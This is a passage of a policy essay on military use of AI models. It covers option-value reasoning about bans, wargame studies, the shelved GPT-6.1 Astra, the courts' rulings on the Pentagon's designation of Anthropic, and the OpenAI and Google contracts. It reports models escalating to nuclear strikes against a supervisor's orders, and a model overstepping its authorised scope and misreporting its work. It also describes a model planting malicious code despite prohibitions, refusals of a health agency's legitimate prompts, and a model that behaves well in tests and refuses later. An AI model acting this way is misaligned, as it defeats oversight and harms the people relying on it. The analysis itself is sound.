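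Collingridge advised choosing decisions whose errors people can discover quickly and correct easily. On that view, a ban with no review is a poor choice, and so is deployment with no plan for withdrawal. If a ban stops deployment but allows research and testing, engineers can go on learning whether the system is getting safer. Heyns's moratorium would have stopped testing as well, so engineers would have lost much of the information that makes waiting worthwhile.

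### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate how these considerations trade off. Suppose a use of AI is not yet safe, and adopting it anyway does 20 more units of harm than good each year. Five years of early use would then do 100 units of net harm. After five years, everyone learns whether the use has become safe. There is a 50 percent chance that it has, in which case it does 6 more units of good than harm each year for the next 15 years, or 90 in total. The expected gain is therefore 45 units.

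A planner who had to choose at the start between using the system for all 20 years and never using it would choose never to use it, which is worth 0. Waiting five years and then deciding is worth 45, so the option value is 45.

Suppose there is also a probability *p* of an emergency in which having the system would be worth 200, and which comes too suddenly for anyone to lift a ban. If officials are free to decide, there is a probability *q* that they start using the system too early, for an average loss of 100*q*, and they stop after five years if the use is still unsafe. They can also use the system in an emergency, and they still get the later gain of 45. Leaving the decision to them is therefore worth 45 + 200*p* − 100*q*.

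Under a ban with a review after five years, nobody suffers the early harm and nobody can meet the emergency. Reviewers should lift the ban if the use has become safe, but with probability *r* they wrongly leave it in place. The reviewable ban is worth 45(1 − *r*). Subtracting one from the other, freedom is better when

200*p* + 45*r* > 100*q*.

The first term is the expected loss from rigidity in an emergency, the second is the loss from keeping a ban after the reason for it has gone, and the third is the loss from haste, both also in expectation. For a permanent ban, *r* equals 1. The table gives the chance of an emergency above which freedom is the better choice.

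| Chance that officials start too early | Against a ban that reviewers wrongly keep 20% of the time | Against a permanent ban |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | Freedom always wins |
| 50% | 20.5% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 40.5% | 22.5% |

If officials have an even chance of starting too early, a 1-in-40 chance of the emergency is enough to make a permanent ban worse than no ban, but the chance must exceed 1 in 5 to do the same for a ban with a fairly good review. The 20-year argument is therefore mostly an argument against bans that nobody revisits. Drafters can also lower *p* by making exceptions for emergencies they can already foresee, such as an incoming missile.

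The result changes for a use that will not become safe, such as mass surveillance. Banning it loses no later gain of 45, so it does not matter if reviewers keep the ban by mistake, and the yearly harm from allowing it rises as models improve. Leaving the military free to use it is then justified only if an emergency is more likely, or if the use would be more valuable in one.

The calculation favors freedom by assuming that officials will end a use that stays unsafe, but Collingridge's dilemma suggests they may not. If they fail to stop half the time, the expected loss from starting early rises from 100 to 175, and the 20.5 percent in the table becomes about 39 percent. The calculation also assumes that an unsafe system works perfectly in the emergency. If the system works only half the time, 200*p* falls to 100*p* and the thresholds double.

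The probabilities are also not independent, because the crisis that makes the system valuable is also when officials are most tempted to rush. The example leaves out how rivals respond, and it leaves out the effects of early use, which might teach engineers how to make the system safe or might entrench a bad design. It also adds up harms and benefits without regard to who receives them, which a person with an intrinsic objection has no reason to accept.

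### Does reliability rise with capability?

The 50 percent in the example is an assumption, and the real figure is an empirical question. Anthropic's claim that frontier models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons is about current models and does not cover how their reliability will change. Much of the recent public evidence comes from language models in simulated crises. These simulations are better evidence of the advice a model might give a commander than of whether a drone can recognise a tank.

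In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead fictional nuclear powers against each other in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action from a ladder of 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention. The simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one to represent an accident.

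At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 percent of the games without a deadline, but in every game with one. It ended up in all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe choice. Gemini once chose all-out war deliberately.

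The 95 percent figure is not a forecast of what these models would tell a real government, because the side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Payne's briefing also described one of the two leaders as an unpredictable risk-taker. The effect of deadlines is the more useful finding, although Payne concedes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. A tester who had seen GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have called it cautious. Michael's case for machine control also rests on a short deadline, a missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond.

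A much larger experiment found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, though they threatened to do so in 8 to 22 percent.

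GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the difference can't come only from the choice of models. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games in Payne's study. Part of the gap arises because each game offered many chances to strike, while Jensen's team asked for a single decision. But a 2 percent chance on each turn would produce a strike in only about a quarter of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged roughly that length. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the setting of Payne's games, which had a live opponent, a running score and sometimes a deadline. To predict how a model will behave in a war, a reviewer has to decide which test is more like a real war.

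Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times and got the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Part of this variation came from running the models at a setting that allows some randomness, but a staff officer would still be right to worry if he got a different recommendation each time he asked. A consistent model isn't necessarily a restrained one, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent of the eight models on these prompts and also chose nuclear use most often. The study has no human baseline, so it can't show whether generals would have been more consistent.

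Neither experiment compares older models with newer ones, but earlier work gives a rough idea of the trend. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) found that models playing national leaders escalated even in scenarios with no initial conflict, and occasionally chose nuclear strikes. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models in 14,400 simulations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that better reasoning did not reduce the danger in these tests and that some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey that covers the same simulations, reports that stronger reasoning often increased the risk. These models are old by the standards of late 2026. The findings are evidence against the assumption that reliability improves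 automatically, but they do not prove that it never will.

A single model is also more reliable on some questions than on others. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked models to judge the 2026 Middle East conflict at successive moments, using only what was known at the time. The models did better on economics and logistics than on politically ambiguous questions involving many parties. A military could reasonably trust a model to plan fuel supplies while doubting its judgment of an enemy's intentions.

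The most direct recent evidence on unauthorised action comes from GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI had planned to launch in October. On 28 September 2026 the company confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report, describes the model as better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorization, continuing without asking permission and sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

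Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", the habit of giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy, but Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The persistence that helps a model overcome obstacles can also lead it to bypass restrictions, which would explain how one version could become less lazy and also get worse at staying within scope. This evidence is a single comparison between two models from one company.

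Tests of three earlier OpenAI models by the UK government's AI Security Institute show a similar pattern. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports how often each model carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack in simulation, planting malicious code in software that other people install. GPT-5.5 never did, in a smaller set of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra, the model released before the shelved one, did in 29.2 percent. GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked even though its instructions prohibited any action they didn't list, and sometimes after reasoning that the action was outside its scope.

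The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have suspected that the targets were not real. The figures also count only completed attacks, so part of the rise may come from newer models succeeding where older ones tried and failed. That should not reassure a commander much, because a more capable system is more likely to succeed when it oversteps, and so to do more damage.

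OpenAI's decision also shows that a developer can catch such a regression before release and hold the model back. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new models leaves military testers little time to find a regression that the developer has missed. If Congress or the department reviewed a ban on fully autonomous weapons and tested only whether the software recognised its targets, it could approve a system that identified targets more accurately than earlier versions but followed orders less reliably.

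## How two courts judged the designation of Anthropic

The government eventually based much of its legal case against Anthropic on the fact that testers can miss what a model will do in the field. Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes at once. Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March 2026. A federal judge in San Francisco set aside one designation in August, and the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the other in September.

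### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Congress wrote section 3252 of Title 10 in 2010, when it feared that a globalised computer industry would let enemies get counterfeit or malicious parts into military networks. The section defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage national security systems, maliciously add unwanted functions to them, or subvert them in other ways. These include systems used to handle intelligence or command forces, and systems that form part of a weapon. The secretary may exclude a supplier from them without the hearing that contractors normally get. But he must determine in writing that no milder measure is reasonably available, and tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered.

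Section 4713 of Title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It refers to "any person" rather than an adversary, and its list of harmful acts includes the much looser verb "manipulate". According to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026), a company has 60 days after receiving notice of its exclusion to petition the D.C. Circuit. Judges had almost no precedent to follow.

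| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious functions, other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, manipulation |
| Who hears the challenge | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Won, 27 August | Lost 2–1, 25 September |

An American company that openly refuses a contract term is hard to describe as an "adversary". It is clearly a "person", and whether it manipulates its own product depends on how broadly a judge reads "manipulate".

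### What the government's record contained

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. It suspended the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's public order and the president's instruction to all agencies. Techdirt's *Hegseth’s War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment* (2026) quotes her finding that the record supported an inference that Anthropic was being punished for criticising the government in the press. Under the injunction, the Pentagon could still stop using Claude and buy from another supplier, provided it did so lawfully.

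In her final ruling of 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she examined the full record the government had compiled to justify the designation and called it slim. The whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the outcome. The department's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

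The memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Michael had said much the same on the podcast, where it was his word against the company's. In court, Anthropic repeated that it can't reach a deployed model. It also declared that it can't see what officers type into Claude and that an update means training a new model. The government stopped contesting the point and offered no evidence to the contrary. Its lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

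Michael's account changed within a week. On 17 March he declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. On 24 March he wrote only about the risk in future updates.

Lin's findings also correct an earlier press report that Anthropic had built its two limits into Claude as well as into the contract. Lin found that the usage policy was purely contractual for the department's work and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it. Claude Gov, the government version of Claude, included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not intervene and Anthropic could not see the scores. The model could still refuse a request, since training can make a model do so.

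The evidence of actual refusals came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency suspected malice or resented the delay. A health agency has legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, and a filter built for the public could easily block those questions. This is a real drawback of guardrails, but it is not evidence of sabotage.

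The government also relied on the question an Anthropic executive had asked a software contractor about an operation. The record did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or something else. Anthropic did not try to stop Claude's use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that he did not object to it. According to Michael's declaration, the alleged demand that officers telephone for exceptions came at a meeting on 4 December 2025. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage limits.

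Lin's order describes no case of Claude refusing or failing during a military operation. Officials could still act on Michael's fear, because a law about risk lets them act before anything goes wrong. But without such a case, the government was relying on a prediction about what Anthropic might do, and Lin wanted to know the basis for it.

### Why Lin found retaliation

Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert acts such as sabotage. Anthropic had said openly what it would not agree to and had offered to help the department move to another supplier. She did not see how months of cordial negotiation suggested that the company would sabotage its model. She reasoned that if stubbornness over terms made a company a potential adversary, the limits Congress had placed on the secretary would be meaningless.

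Hegseth had also skipped the safeguards. He asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any, including the obvious option to stop buying Claude.

The First Amendment claim depended on the government's motive. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have designated the company anyway. Its lawyers argued that it would have done so even if Anthropic had refused the contract term silently. Lin was not persuaded, because the two limits had been in force for two years without alarming anyone, and talk of a supply chain risk began only after newspapers reported the dispute. Michael's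 memorandum also listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

Lin also thought that officials' behavior, apart from the legal justifications they wrote, was incompatible with a real fear of sabotage. Michael thought a contract was close on the day Anthropic received its notice. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

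Hegseth's announcement had gone further than any designation could, forbidding every contractor, supplier or partner of the military to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The government conceded that no statute allowed this ban but never withdrew it. Over a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, and the company estimated that it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients if the measures stood. Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply, since the company could have cleared up the misunderstanding about access in advance.

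Anthropic lost part of its case before Lin, who rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the government in the other case, criticised the ruling the next day. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that national security must not end judicial review, but argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

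On a more innocent reading than Lin's, Hegseth made the threats to pressure Anthropic into accepting a contract term, and carried them out because it refused. That would be hard bargaining, perhaps unlawful on other grounds, but not punishment for speech. The president's and Hegseth's posts are full of complaints about ideology and rhetoric, which makes this reading harder to defend, but the D.C. Circuit adopted something close to it.

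### The D.C. Circuit's answer

The D.C. Circuit had already sided with the government once. On 8 April, Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the designation under section 4713 while they considered it. In the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), they weighed one company's financial losses against the harm of forcing the military to keep an unwanted supplier in wartime, and did not address the merits. They used Amodei's own statements against him. He had said publicly that most customers would be unaffected, and had told his staff that the public saw them as heroes. The judges also instructed both sides to explain how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, though most of the public argument had been about what it could do afterwards.

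At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Henderson thought the department's action was a "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

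The judges divided the same way on 25 September. Katsas wrote for himself and Rao, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a report on a site that follows AI lawsuits, quotes the opinion at length. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that they made no difference, because the statutory definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training, so each new version could deny the department some function it wants. The company's lack of a remote off switch therefore did not help its case. Katsas wrote that the department needs new versions and cannot use systems "trapped in amber".

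Henderson objected that "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Judges often interpret a general word by the words around it, and under that approach "manipulate" covers only deliberate and deceptive subversion. She did not think Congress meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

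Her warning is persuasive because the majority's definition is so broad. Developers train nearly every commercial model to decline some requests. If that counts as manipulation, most AI suppliers meet the definition and the secretary chooses which of them to exclude. The law requires him to consider less intrusive measures, but the majority accepted his preference for "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into each contractor's use of Claude.

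The difference between the statutes explains only part of the split between the courts. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, but the two courts disagreed on the Constitution. Lin saw no urgency that could justify acting before Anthropic had been heard. The D.C. Circuit majority did see such urgency, and added that an earlier hearing would not have helped because the company had since received the evidence, answered it and lost. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's objection that the department was meanwhile requiring it to supply Claude for up to six more months, which is hard to reconcile with treating the company as an urgent threat.

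The judges seem to have had different statements in mind when they ruled on speech. The majority held that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a term, not for supporting tighter regulation of AI. Lin had found that the government punished Anthropic for something narrower, its public criticism of the Pentagon's position in this negotiation. She was also judging the president's ban and Hegseth's boycott, which contained far more evidence of anger than the formal exclusion did. But Hegseth ordered that exclusion in the same post that denounced the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the majority's distinction does not explain why he mentioned rhetoric.

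### Does opacity support unrestricted use?

After the government gave up the claim about remote access, its argument depended on the fact that nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights. Testers can only try examples, so a supplier could train in a refusal that they would not find. The department therefore had to trust the supplier, and it no longer trusted Anthropic.

Arithmetic supports the worry about testing. If a new version refuses one in 10,000 of the requests that officers make, a tester who tries 1,000 of them at random has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no refusal. Testers do much better when they know which requests to try, however, and Anthropic had announced exactly which uses it objected to. They would do worse if a supplier trained its model to behave well in tests and refuse later. Lin noted that the government had produced no evidence that its existing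 tests would miss such tampering.

None of this supports an "any lawful use" clause. The government said in a filing in Lin's court that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, signing the clause would not have made Claude any safer to rely on. Lin also concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting the terms.

Opacity gives better support for excluding a particular supplier. Accidental errors can occur almost anywhere, but a hostile engineer can make a model fail when it matters most, so it is reasonable to ask more of a supplier one distrusts. That argument depends on the supplier's intentions, however, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other black box, so only trust set Anthropic apart. The D.C. Circuit's majority did not have to consider motive because its definition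 did not require one, but without motive the argument from opacity applies equally to every supplier. The majority might reply that a company with declared limits is more likely to train refusals into its models, whatever its reasons. That is plausible, but excluding suppliers on that basis penalises them for disclosing their limits and misses any that keep their limits secret.

The argument made by the Pentagon's lawyers is also a good reason for one of the two limits that the Pentagon had refused to sign. If testing cannot rule out a hidden refusal, it cannot rule out a hidden tendency to pick the wrong target either. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in nearly a third of the British institute's simulated runs, though no one accused OpenAI of sabotage. The argument counts most heavily against using these models where nobody can check their output in time, as with a weapon that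 fires without further human action. Opacity is no reason to give up uses such as writing summaries for an analyst, who can catch a mistake and ask again.

It is less relevant to the limit on surveillance. Anthropic told the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a complaint about reliability. But Anthropic's main objection would apply even if the model were perfectly transparent.

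The two courts also disagreed about future versions of the model. Lin treated a future version as a problem for later, because the department decides when to install it and can refuse. The majority reasoned that a military that must keep updating already depends on the next version. Both descriptions are accurate. Hegseth's rule that the department adopt new models within 30 days of release makes the majority's point more pressing, but he wrote that rule and could give testers more time. According to Wang (2026), in *Anthropic v. Hegseth and DOD at the D.C. Circuit*, the judges had asked at the May hearing how to give a static ruling on a technology whose abilities and risks keep changing. The majority resolved this by leaving the assessment to the secretary.

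### What the rulings leave open

Neither court decided whether Claude was fit to direct a weapon, or whether existing law protects Americans well enough from bulk analysis of their data. Lin presented Anthropic's views on both questions as the company's beliefs. She said repeatedly that the department could choose another supplier, and her judgment does not require it to buy Claude or accept any guardrail. The D.C. Circuit held that the secretary "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse) because balancing the risks of a new technology was his responsibility, but that does not mean he chose well.

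The rulings make it riskier for a supplier to insist on a contractual guardrail. A supplier that refused a term used to risk losing the contract. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, it also risks being barred from subcontracting on other companies' work for the department, and it cannot defend itself by showing good faith. The exclusion does not extend to work that contractors do for other customers. Few companies will take this risk over a limit they care about only moderately.

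On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026) sets out the petition's arguments. The company says the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility, and accepted one sentence about urgency as enough reason for him to skip advance notice. It says it received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations, for which the same court has required notice unless the government shows a specific need to act first. It also says the majority overlooked the retaliatory motive in Hegseth's words.

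The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, put that appeal on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The designation under section 4713 remains in force with no end date, though Hegseth or a successor can lift it without anyone else's approval.

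## What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI was negotiating a contract that accepted the "all lawful uses" clause while Anthropic was refusing it. OpenAI and the Pentagon reached agreement on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. The talks had taken a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called them rushed. Google accepted a similar clause in April. Both companies say they have kept limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons, the two uses Anthropic had tried to exclude. Either the Pentagon gave them terms it had denied Anthropic, or their limits are weaker than the ones Anthropic wanted.

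### OpenAI's red lines and its contract

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract excerpts on the same page set narrower limits. They allow the department to use the system for all lawful purposes, and they bar the system from controlling autonomous weapons by itself only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

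The contract also cites Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, which allows autonomous weapons that pass its tests and reviews. The published clause would not exclude a weapon that had passed them all, although OpenAI's red line would. In July the company restated the broader limit when it published principles for national security work. These rule out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, with no mention of what policy requires. OpenAI says the principles also cover its existing contract with the department.

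Lawyers noticed the gap within days. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI wrote that the only real restriction beyond obeying the law was obeying department policy, which the department can change at any time. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, that the contract said "all lawful use" and that most of what followed was "window dressing".

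### Freezing the law at a date

OpenAI anticipated the objection that laws change. Its page says that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so use of its models must still meet those standards if the government later relaxes them. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

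In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue that the published words do not achieve this. Their closest precedent is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). Regulators had persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting rules, which Congress then abolished. The banks' contracts required them to comply with all applicable statutes, and the Supreme Court took that to include later ones. Lawyers who want a contract to apply the law as it stood on a particular date write a freezing clause, found mostly in international investment agreements. OpenAI's extracts contain no such clause. They give the directive's date, 25 January 2023, but Howard and Versweyveld think that sentence only describes the directive and creates no new duty. A judge might give the date more weight, because courts are reluctant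 to treat a contract term as empty. Mulligan's account of what OpenAI intended, however, would carry little weight unless the Pentagon had shared that intention.

Some of their other precedents fit less well. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a railway had given an injured couple free passes for life, Congress later banned free passes, and the Supreme Court refused to enforce the deal. The case shows that a contract cannot override a stricter law passed later, whereas OpenAI's problem is a looser law. If Congress permitted a use that it now forbids, the department could still keep a promise not to use OpenAI's models for it, just as a tenant can promise not to keep a dog although dogs are legal. A contract that names the forbidden use itself, as Anthropic requested, can therefore still prohibit that use after the law is loosened. The savings banks in *Winstar* also won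 their claim for breach of contract, so the government may be free to change the law but still have to pay for breaking a promise.

If a later secretary replaced the directive with one that no longer required human control, Howard and Versweyveld's reading implies that OpenAI's limit on weapons would shrink immediately, without any change to the contract. On OpenAI's reading, the 2023 rules would still apply. But even a proper freezing clause might not help if the text stayed the same and the Pentagon's lawyers reinterpreted it. Tillipman (2026) makes this point about surveillance law in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. The two sides may agree today on what the Fourth Amendment forbids, but the government interprets it first, and often alone, when it decides whether to go ahead. Freezing the law also preserves its existing gaps, including the one for bulk purchases of Americans' data, which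 worried Amodei.

### The word "intentionally"

OpenAI's original terms prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. That ban did not cover monitoring under a few rules, and records sold by data brokers may not have counted as private. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and many people deleted ChatGPT. On 2 March OpenAI published new wording, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence also bans deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data.

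This addition covers the commercial purchases that Michael and Amodei had argued over. As worded, it gave OpenAI something close to the term over which the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The next day, however, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited a report that nobody had formally signed it yet. OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement, but the two sentences of contract language OpenAI published do not contain that promise.

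Tillipman sees two weaknesses in the amendment. It opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which could make the ban depend on the government's view of those laws. The word "intentionally" may also excuse surveillance that happens as a by-product. For example, an analyst might ask the model to map everyone in contact with a foreign suspect and get back the names and movements of 500 Americans. Because the analyst was looking for foreign contacts, the department could say it had not intentionally monitored anyone in the United States, even though it would hold the same records as if it had.

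Some allowance for accidents is reasonable, because without one a single American name in a foreign search would breach the contract. The parties to the Anthropic talks had spent months on that sort of problem. Tillipman suggests either defining surveillance to include incidental results that the user could have foreseen, or setting procedures for handling such results. An accident would then trigger a duty, such as reporting or deleting the records, and officials would not have to argue about what the analyst intended.

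### Cloud deployment and classifiers

OpenAI relies more on engineering than on its contract language. It supplies the models only through the cloud, not on edge devices (computers on board a drone or other equipment). It also keeps control of what it calls the safety stack, which includes classifiers. These are smaller models that check the main model's inputs and outputs and can block them. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it verify for itself that nobody has crossed its red lines.

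The cloud rule makes it hard to put the model in charge of a weapon at the front, where an enemy can jam the radio link. It does much less to limit the work before a strike. Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, cites an unnamed source who said that large models in the cloud can do much of the work of identifying and tracking targets, and that mass surveillance needs so much data that it would run in the cloud anyway.

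The classifiers are the part of the agreement best suited to changing risks, because OpenAI can tighten them without reopening the contract if a new model starts exceeding its instructions. But they detect some kinds of misuse better than others. A request to match two lists of phone numbers looks the same whether the people on the lists are foreign agents or American protesters, and a classifier can't look up the legal authority for the search.

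If OpenAI's description is accurate, it can interrupt a military task, which Judge Lin found Anthropic could not do. The Pentagon told the courts that it excluded Anthropic partly because of the risk that a supplier could interrupt a task, yet it signed with a company that claims the right to run and update its own filters. Perhaps it trusted OpenAI more, or perhaps OpenAI has less control in practice than it describes. Tillipman asks which term would prevail if a filter blocked a lawful use, and notes that Hegseth favoured models without such constraints in his January memorandum. Altman told his staff that he hoped the government would want OpenAI's models "even if our safety stack annoys them".

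More of the contract documents became public in September, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February, with a section on "System Oversight" that the government had blacked out completely. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may contain one. The amendment also allows OpenAI's engineers to work in combatant commands, where their task is to help staff use the system, not to inspect how they use it.

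Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause in the same release in which the Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI's model. OpenAI says the clause comes from a draft and it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then told the reporter to disregard the confirmation while the department looked into it. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon at some point asked for a model that refused less. Mulligan had written in March that the department was not asking the company to change how its models behaved, and described the department's position as "refuse whatever requests you want". She may have meant only the final round of talks.

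### What OpenAI could do about a breach

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, and that it does not expect this to happen. Under ordinary federal contract rules, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards. OpenAI's position may be even weaker. HigherGov, a database of public contracts, lists its 2025 award as an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible arrangement outside most of those rules, and shows that the department extended it to June 2027. Tillipman explains that the law on contract disputes does not apply to such agreements, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI has not published any beyond the right to leave.

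Leaving the contract is a poor remedy for misuse. OpenAI could do so only after the misuse had happened and it had found out, and it would have to withdraw every harmless use of its models along with the harmful one. The government might also refuse to let OpenAI leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that officials were prepared to use government powers to keep Claude until they had a replacement. A supplier that insists on its own reading of a contract also risks the designation that Anthropic received. A filter that blocks the harmful request avoids most of these problems, as long as the Pentagon tolerates it.

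### Google's pledge and how it ended

Google had started with a much stricter rule. In 2017 it joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video and later grew into the Maven Smart System. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work. In June 2018 Google said it would let the contract lapse, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a list of AI applications the company would not pursue. The list included weapons, other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Pichai said Google would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

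Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its research laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, justified the change in a company blog post. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and that countries were competing to lead in it. They argued that democracies should win that competition, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

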